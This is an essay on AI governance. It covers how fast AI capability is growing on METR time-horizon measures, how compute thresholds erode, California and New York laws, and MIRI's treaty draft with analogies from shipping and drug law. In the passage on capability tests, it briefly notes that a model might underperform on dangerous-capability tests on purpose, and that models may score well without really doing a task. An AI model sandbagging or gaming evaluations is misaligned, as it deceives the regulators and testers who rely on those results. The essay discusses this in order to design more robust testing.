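*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling every 4.7 months. Recent growth seems faster. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person roughly a working week.

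Estimates of any one model's time horizon are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range equal to fifteen months of progress at a four-month doubling time. If a law had applied to models with a horizon above 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether it covered Claude Opus 4.6.

The trend is firmer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Changing the four-month doubling time by 10 per cent either way gives growth of between 70 and 180 times over 27 months. It remains possible that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled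 people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

METR has also had trouble keeping its tests hard enough. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It released longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November, almost ten months after the January suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

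Some of the new tasks require judgment, and models did much worse on them. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A single growth rate for "AI capability" therefore does not show how much performance differs between kinds of task.

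### Benchmarks and real work

AI agents appear less capable on real work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure, a gap of about five doublings. If both measures grew at the same rate, performance on real work would be about twenty months behind the benchmark, but Naam argues that the gap is growing.

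OpenAI's figures still imply fast growth at lower success rates. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of task they can handle doubles in less than seven months. This is only a rough check, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Even a seven-month doubling time would mean 14-fold growth over 27 months.

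Progress may also be accelerating. METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

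Other companies may not have accelerated as much. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam treats five points as roughly one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon, so the two rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. His conversion is based on METR's data, so these figures do not independently confirm METR's doubling times.

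### What happens to a compute threshold

A compute threshold becomes outdated because developers find better training methods and data, which let later models match earlier ones with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by researchers from Epoch AI and elsewhere, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen nearly threefold a year. The 95 per cent range for the halving time was five to fourteen months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction by a factor of 5.3 to 1.8.

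The table gives the number that would be needed to catch the same capability as $10^{25}$ operations did at the start.

| Delay | Low estimate (1.8-fold a year) | Central estimate (3-fold) | High estimate (5.3-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $7.4 \times 10^{24}$ | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | $4.4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 11 months | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ |
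| 27 months | $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ | $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ |

After 27 months, the threshold would need to fall by a factor of about 12 on the central estimate, with a range of 4 to 42. On the central estimate, about 850 Nvidia H100 chips could then do in 29 days what had taken 10,000 chips. That is slightly more than the 757 that the new BIS rule lets a foreign data centre rent to Chinese customers without a licence. The same gains therefore weaken chip controls, even though a chip's measured performance does not change.

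The 2024 estimate used models released up to 2023 and measured how well they predicted text, so it may not describe current systems well. A public contest to train a small language model faster gives a more recent figure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants cut the training time on fixed hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold improvement since May 2024. That is a five- to sixfold improvement a year over roughly two years, near the top of Epoch AI's range. Some of the gain probably came from making better use of the chips, which saves time without reducing the number of operations counted toward a legal threshold. Methods that work on a small model may also help less on a large one.

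A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Leading developers keep increasing the compute they use, so a threshold that once covered only a few of the most advanced models comes to include many ordinary ones. Regulators would have to lower the threshold to catch every model above a certain level of danger, but they would probably have to raise it to catch only the leading models. The AI Act, which lets the Commission amend its $10^{25}$ threshold, refers both to algorithmic improvements and to keeping up with the state of the art, and these can require opposite changes.

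### How California and New York update their definitions

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of advanced AI to publish certain safety information and report serious incidents. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must assess the definitions every year and recommend any changes to the legislature, but it cannot make the changes itself.

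The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour compute over capability, because a developer can estimate compute in advance but learns a model's capability only after training. But under the law, the definition should also apply to models at the frontier of AI development, so the department could reasonably recommend a higher compute threshold, even as training runs that use less compute produce more capable models.

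A new California law normally takes effect on the January 1 after it passes. If legislators acted on the first recommendations during 2027, the new definition would probably take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. By then, on the central estimate, developers could use about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations to match the capability of a model trained with $10^{26}$. Legislators can make a law take effect immediately by a two-thirds vote in each house.

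New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators revised it in 2026 to follow SB 53 more closely, with the same compute threshold. They also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules and must report every year. The office could set rules on details such as how developers count operations. But a general rulemaking power does not normally let an agency replace a number written in a statute, so changing the threshold would probably require legislation in New York too.

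### Prohibitions that do not depend on capability

These growth rates raise a reasonable worry that lists will fall behind AI if they use numbers that stand in for capability, but many prohibitions contain no such number. The EU's ban on systems intended to create intimate images of people without their consent applies equally to a crude program from 2017 and a much better one from 2026. Task length may have grown 45-fold while the gap was open, but the wording needed to close it hardly changed. The ban's test for safeguards refers to the state of the art, so it can also keep up without an amendment.

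Better AI can still weaken such a ban. If more people can make convincing images on their own computers, the ban becomes harder to enforce, but the list of prohibited practices would not be the cause.

Lists of companies and chips go out of date when firms reorganise or redesign their products. A regulator needs to know how quickly firms can do this, and METR's trend gives little guidance on that.

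The mismatch is most serious for rules about what a model can do, such as carry out a cyberattack or conduct AI research without human help. If a regulator revises such a rule once a year, models may go from failing most of the relevant tasks to completing most of them between revisions. A broad description of the dangerous ability could stay accurate for longer, but someone would have to decide which models have it.

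### Schedules, indexes and tests

The simplest way to slow the erosion of a threshold is to start with a margin. If regulators expect to revise the threshold once a year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, they can set it at a third of the level that concerns them. At the same rate, a 27-month cycle requires a twelvefold margin. The extra coverage costs money because companies with weaker models also have to comply.

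A schedule that tightens the threshold in steps would reduce this problem. Starting from $10^{25}$ and falling threefold a year, the limit would be $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ after one year and $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ after three. Companies would know the limits in advance, and no agency would need to approve each step. But legislators would have to guess the rate, and any error would grow each year. After three years, the limit would have fallen 27-fold, whereas the cut needed would have been sixfold on the low estimate and almost 150-fold on the high one.

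Companies could get round a schedule of limits by finishing large training runs just before each new limit takes effect, as Chinese companies hurried to buy chips before new export rules. Legislators could reduce this incentive by applying each new limit to existing models, but those models' developers would then face duties they had not planned for. A power to adjust the schedule, as in the Montreal Protocol, would let regulators correct it if it proved wrong.

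Distillation is a problem for any compute threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, so the small model can gain abilities beyond what its own training compute would suggest. A law could also count the larger model's compute, but a developer using someone else's model may not know that figure. A developer can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which may improve the results without adding to training compute.

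An index would follow actual progress instead of a forecast. OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models has improved and proposed this as a measure for pacing AI development, according to thezvi, in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th word of a test text with $N$ words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. OpenAI's proposal concerns pacing, but a legislature could use the same measure to lower a compute threshold whenever developers reached the same perplexity with fewer operations.

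A developer could improve its perplexity score by training on the test text, or slow the index by withholding its best results. Scores are also hard to compare when models divide text into different units. Perplexity does not reflect gains from later training, such as the reinforcement learning that has improved coding and mathematics, so the index would tighten the threshold too slowly as those gains made models more capable.

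The larger difficulty is getting the data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that details of the company's methods were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That safety concern is fair, and it means that a public index would probably rely on older or incomplete data, while a confidential one would require companies to trust the official who calculated it. That official would also have much of the power to change the threshold, even if the change were legally automatic.

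Capability tests remove the need to infer ability from compute, but they take much more time and resources to apply. A METR evaluation involves about a thousand runs, with six attempts at each task, and normally takes at least one to two weeks. Reviewers have to look for cases where the model scored well without really doing the task. A regulator would also need access to the model, secure facilities and specialists, who are scarce.

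Developers have an incentive to make their models do badly on tests that could lead to a ban. They could submit an early version, give the model poor tools or train it to refuse the relevant tasks. A sufficiently capable model might also underperform deliberately. Testers can partly guard against this by first training the model on similar tasks, but a low score never proves that the model lacks the ability. Testing every model would be wasteful, so a regulator could use a low compute threshold to decide which ones to test. Small errors in the threshold would then matter less, because exceeding it would lead to a test and not directly to a ban. The test would still need to be replaced regularly, and METR took almost ten months to replace a test suite that was nearly too easy after one month.

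## Proposals for a standing technical body on AI prohibitions

The most detailed published plan for a standing body comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text under which one official could lower a training limit in a day. The United States and China would then have 30 days to confirm the new limit. Most campaigns for international AI "red lines" have not produced plans this detailed, but shipping treaties and American drug law both have working procedures for quick changes.

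### Who could change the rules in MIRI's draft

The draft prohibits training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and requires approval for runs above $10^{22}$. It bans chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities and restricts research that would make AI training much more efficient. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The Council would appoint a Director-General to run a Coalition Technical Body for a four-year term, and could recall the Director-General at any time.

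If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the training thresholds, the limit on clusters or the boundaries of restricted research with immediate effect. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council unanimously approves it. The Technical Body can also revise technical definitions and inspection methods through the ordinary procedure, subject to a veto by any Council member. Amendments to the treaty take effect as soon as the Council members agree on them, and they bind all the other parties.

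Parties cannot opt out of individual changes. A country that objects can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Even after leaving, it could face "Protective Actions", which may include military strikes, if it tried to build superintelligence. By joining, a country outside the Council would therefore accept, more or less permanently, whatever the United States and China later agreed.

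The draft requires both governments to approve an emergency change, but an ordinary technical change seems to stand until one of them objects, and the draft sets no deadline for objecting. It also omits the article on restricted research from the list of articles that the Technical Body may revise through the ordinary procedure, although that article is written as if the procedure applies. Negotiators could easily fix both problems.

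### Red lines without a revision clause

More than 300 prominent people have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025 that asks governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. It offers examples but endorses none, and leaves the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". The campaign says a future treaty should have a clear list of prohibitions, a way of verifying compliance and an independent body to oversee implementation. It does not say who could change the list, by what vote, how soon a change would become binding or whether a state could decline it. CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* suggests that the UN's scientific panel on AI could define the lines and states could then endorse them, but this suggestion concerns only the first version of the list.

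A campaign that needs broad support has good reason to leave such questions open. Some of the prohibitions it suggests would also need little revision. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, for example, contains no number that can go out of date. But the campaign also suggests prohibiting the uncontrolled release of AI agents that find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Whether an agent falls under that ban would depend on how fast defenders can make repairs at the time, so somebody would have to keep reassessing which agents it covers.

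The campaign proposes that experts in each affected field should help define what is prohibited, and notes that the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, began listing AI misuse risks in a March 2026 report. Several existing bodies could then each maintain the prohibitions in their own field. This would be easier to set up than a new organisation, though no existing body is an obvious choice for subjects such as AI systems that copy themselves.

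An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows from both the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which differ greatly in how they handle revision. The chemical treaty has a simplified procedure for technical changes. Scher and colleagues point out that governments have never amended the nuclear treaty and have instead adapted it through conferences every five years.

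Other proposals would rely less on a list. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a joint project with a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that governments founded in 1964. The partners could change many safety rules inside the project without amending a prohibition. They would still have to define AGI, because the definition would determine what everyone else was forbidden to build.

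### How shipping rules change by silence

Tacit acceptance under the 1974 SOLAS treaty begins when a committee of governments adopts an amendment by a two-thirds vote. Governments then have one to two years to object. Unless enough of them do, the amendment takes effect six months after that period ends for all governments except those that objected, according to the text on the legal database i-law. A government that accepts the amendment but needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year. This procedure does not cover the treaty's articles or the general provisions in the first chapter of its annex. Changes to those apply only to governments that expressly accept them.

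The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 after leaving with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Governments adopted a first set of new rules in April 1988, including a requirement for indicators on the bridge showing whether the doors were shut. According to i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, these rules took effect on 22 October 1989, and a further set, adopted in October 1988, took effect on 29 April 1990. Both sets took effect 18 months after adoption, the shortest time the treaty allows. The first took effect more than 31 months after the disaster.

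That was fast for this procedure, since the amendments of 1981 and 1983 each took about three years. The waiting periods give shipowners time to refit vessels and governments time to change their laws, but an AI developer could do a great deal in 18 months.

### How emergency drug listings expire

American drug law works in the opposite order, with a ban first and the full decision later. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) uses the Attorney General's emergency power to place a new drug temporarily in the most restricted category. Under the regulation reproduced by FindLaw, it must give 30 days' notice, publish its grounds and notify the health department. According to Drug Policy Facts, it must also consider the drug's history and current pattern of abuse, how widespread and serious the abuse is, and the risk to public health. The listing lasts two years, and the government can extend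 it by one more while it completes the ordinary procedure. It must then list the drug permanently or release it.

On 24 November 2010, the DEA announced that it would list five synthetic cannabinoids, which shops were selling as herbal incense. The ban took effect 97 days later, on 1 March 2011. A temporary listing then lasted a year and could be extended by six months, which the DEA did. Congress passed an act listing all five permanently in July 2012, seven weeks before the extension ran out. The act also doubled the length of both temporary listings and extensions, according to the notes to the statute on CustomsMobile.

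An expiry date does not always force a decision. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily listed a whole family of chemicals related to the opioid fentanyl. Congress repeatedly extended the listing and made it permanent only in July 2025, more than seven years later.

| Procedure | Who decides | When the change binds | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, emergency change | Director-General | At once, but it lapses after 30 days unless the US and China approve | Leaving the treaty |
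| MIRI draft, amendment | The US and China together | On their agreement | Leaving the treaty |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| SOLAS, technical rules | Two thirds of governments voting, unless enough others object afterwards | Usually 18 to 24 months after adoption | Objecting, or a temporary exemption |
| US temporary drug listing | One agency | After at least 30 days, for up to three years | None during that period |

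### An illustration: one gap under two procedures

Suppose a treaty with 100 parties bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and has no other limits. Its technical staff discover that developers are using a new method to train equally capable models with a fifth of the computing power, so the staff want to lower the limit to $2 \times 10^{23}$. Everything in this example is invented except the timetables.

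With tacit acceptance on the fastest shipping timetable, governments adopt the new limit immediately and it binds 18 months later. It fails if 34 of the 100 governments object. If only ten object, it binds the other 90, but that helps little if the ten include the countries with the largest AI companies. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, the limit will need to be about $3.8 \times 10^{22}$ by the time it takes effect.

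MIRI's emergency procedure lowers the limit the same day. If either Council member withholds approval, the old limit returns after 30 days and developers can resume.

Over the first $T$ months, tacit acceptance provides $T - 18$ months of protection. The emergency procedure provides one month for certain and the remaining $T - 1$ if the Council approves. If the chance of approval is $p$, the emergency procedure gives more protection on average when

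$$p > \frac{T - 19}{T - 1}.$$

A 22 per cent chance of approval is enough over two years, but 69 per cent is needed over five, because a late rule that stays in force gradually catches up. The shorter period seems more relevant to a training limit, which is unlikely to be much use after five years. The calculation leaves out objections to the tacit procedure and the harm a mistaken limit would do.

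An emergency change that lasted a year, as the first cannabinoid listings did, would provide twelve months of protection in the first two years even if the Council never approved it, compared with six months under tacit acceptance. But governments would be accepting a year of restrictions that they might oppose.

### Tightening, relaxing and redefining

The DEA's temporary power can only add drugs to the list. The emergency power in MIRI's proposal also seems meant for tightening, since it applies when inaction is dangerous, but the text does not rule out using it to loosen a limit. The Technical Body can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical AI and self-driving cars, even from the ban on the largest training runs, unless a Council member objects.

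If industry captured the body, it would probably do so through these exemptions. One exemption could allow a company to train a model that its rivals may not, and many general-purpose models have some medical use. The Council's vetoes are a partial safeguard, but the American and Chinese governments each have large AI companies to protect. It would be safer to let the body tighten limits quickly but require a published explanation and a period for objections before any exemption takes effect. The body would still need a quick way to withdraw a limit set by mistake, and an expiry date provides one.

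Definitions are harder to delegate than numerical limits, but they are often what needs to change, as with chips rented abroad. MIRI's draft therefore lets the Technical Body change the boundaries of restricted research and requires every party to penalize people who cross them. In principle, a researcher's legal project could become punishable within a day.

The body could prohibit work on a method immediately, without penalizing anyone who stopped promptly when told. Thirty days' notice, as in drug law, would be fairer, but a researcher could use the time to publish the method, and a ban would then achieve little.

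For training runs that need approval, MIRI's draft also limits developers to a list of permitted techniques. If the list is revised slowly, this delays developers instead of leaving new techniques unrestricted, which is an advantage when nobody can predict the next technique. But a treaty body would have to approve much of the ordinary engineering that goes into a large model, and the list would not affect secret training runs.

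### Votes, evidence and appeals

The argument over whether a majority may bind a dissenting state matters especially for AI, because two countries dominate its development. MIRI's draft reflects this by giving both a veto. MIRI expects other powerful states to seek seats on the Council, but each new member would add another veto and make revision harder.

An AI treaty could adapt the rule in shipping law that lets objecting countries block an amendment if together they have half the world's tonnage. If the treaty counted computing power instead, the United States could probably block a change alone and China could not. China would have little reason to accept that, so the treaty might need a formula that gave the United States and China each a veto without naming them.

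Any such body also needs evidence that companies would rather keep secret. MIRI's draft requires the developer's government to submit all training code and data before a training run above $10^{22}$ operations. Staff can examine sensitive material under supervision, and inspectors may not take data away. But the Technical Body must pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments, so a French or Korean company could reasonably fear that its methods would reach its largest competitors.

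Another weakness is that there is no duty to give reasons for technical changes, as there is when the Council circulates an amendment. Governments outside the Council would have to trust a new limit without seeing why it was necessary. Independent experts with access to the confidential evidence could at least confirm that it supported the change.

Under the draft, a government accused by another country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The Council then decides by consensus, with no exception for an accused member, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Researchers can ask the Technical Body to reconsider a boundary, but they have no independent tribunal to appeal to.

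Drug law also bars court review of a temporary listing, as PolicyRisk notes, although the Supreme Court said in *Touby* that a defendant could challenge one during a criminal trial. An AI body could similarly put a change into effect immediately and let a panel of judges review it within, say, 60 days. That would protect people from arbitrary rules without giving every company a way to delay them.

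### Limits that nobody can check

The power to lower a threshold is useful only if inspectors can detect violations of the new one. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$. They think intelligence agencies could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. Finding data centres with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

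If training methods improved threefold a year, the largest safe unmonitored cluster would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year and about two after two years. Within a few years, ordinary consumer computers could exceed the safe limit. No amendment procedure, however fast, can solve this, because the body would eventually have no safe threshold that anyone could enforce.

This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as chips, though it openly expresses reluctance to do so. It also warns of sudden jumps in efficiency, citing an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. An emergency power makes most sense for such a jump, since governments can plan for a steady trend.

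Research is much harder to monitor than chips. The draft relies on interviews, intelligence agencies and protection for whistleblowers, including asylum. These might expose a large secret programme, but a few people working on ordinary computers could escape notice. A ban on a commercial practice is easier to check, because a company that sells a prohibited service usually has to advertise it.

### Would the leading states accept it?

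MIRI's researchers concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this in the conference version published in July.

The clearest sign of American opposition came in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to impose centralised control on AI. China has been friendlier to international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but mainly for cooperation and common standards, which is a very different commitment from accepting a body that could change binding limits on Chinese companies.

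The EU has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which sets out general principles and contains no technical thresholds to revise. Letting an outside body amend prohibitions would be awkward for the EU, which has withheld that power from its own Commission.

The red-lines campaign is more optimistic. It points out that the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI at a summit in 2026. Both steps are encouraging, but neither involved giving up control over future rules. The campaign also counts Vice President JD Vance among the supporters of binding international guardrails, but does not quote him. He warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

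One answer to this reluctance is to start small. Scher and colleagues describe a path that begins with declarations and shared information, then moves to notification of large training runs and only later to binding limits. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version published online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against smaller first steps on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. The gradual path seems more realistic, since the two governments could see how a technical body behaved before giving it any power. But it would take time that MIRI believes the world may not have.

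The campaign's other answer is to begin with willing countries, which is how the treaty banning landmines began, without the largest military powers. That would not work for a limit on training, because most of the largest training runs take place in the two countries most likely to stay out. It could work for bans on particular uses, such as passing AI systems off as human, because member countries could enforce them against any company that wanted to sell in their markets, wherever it trained its model.
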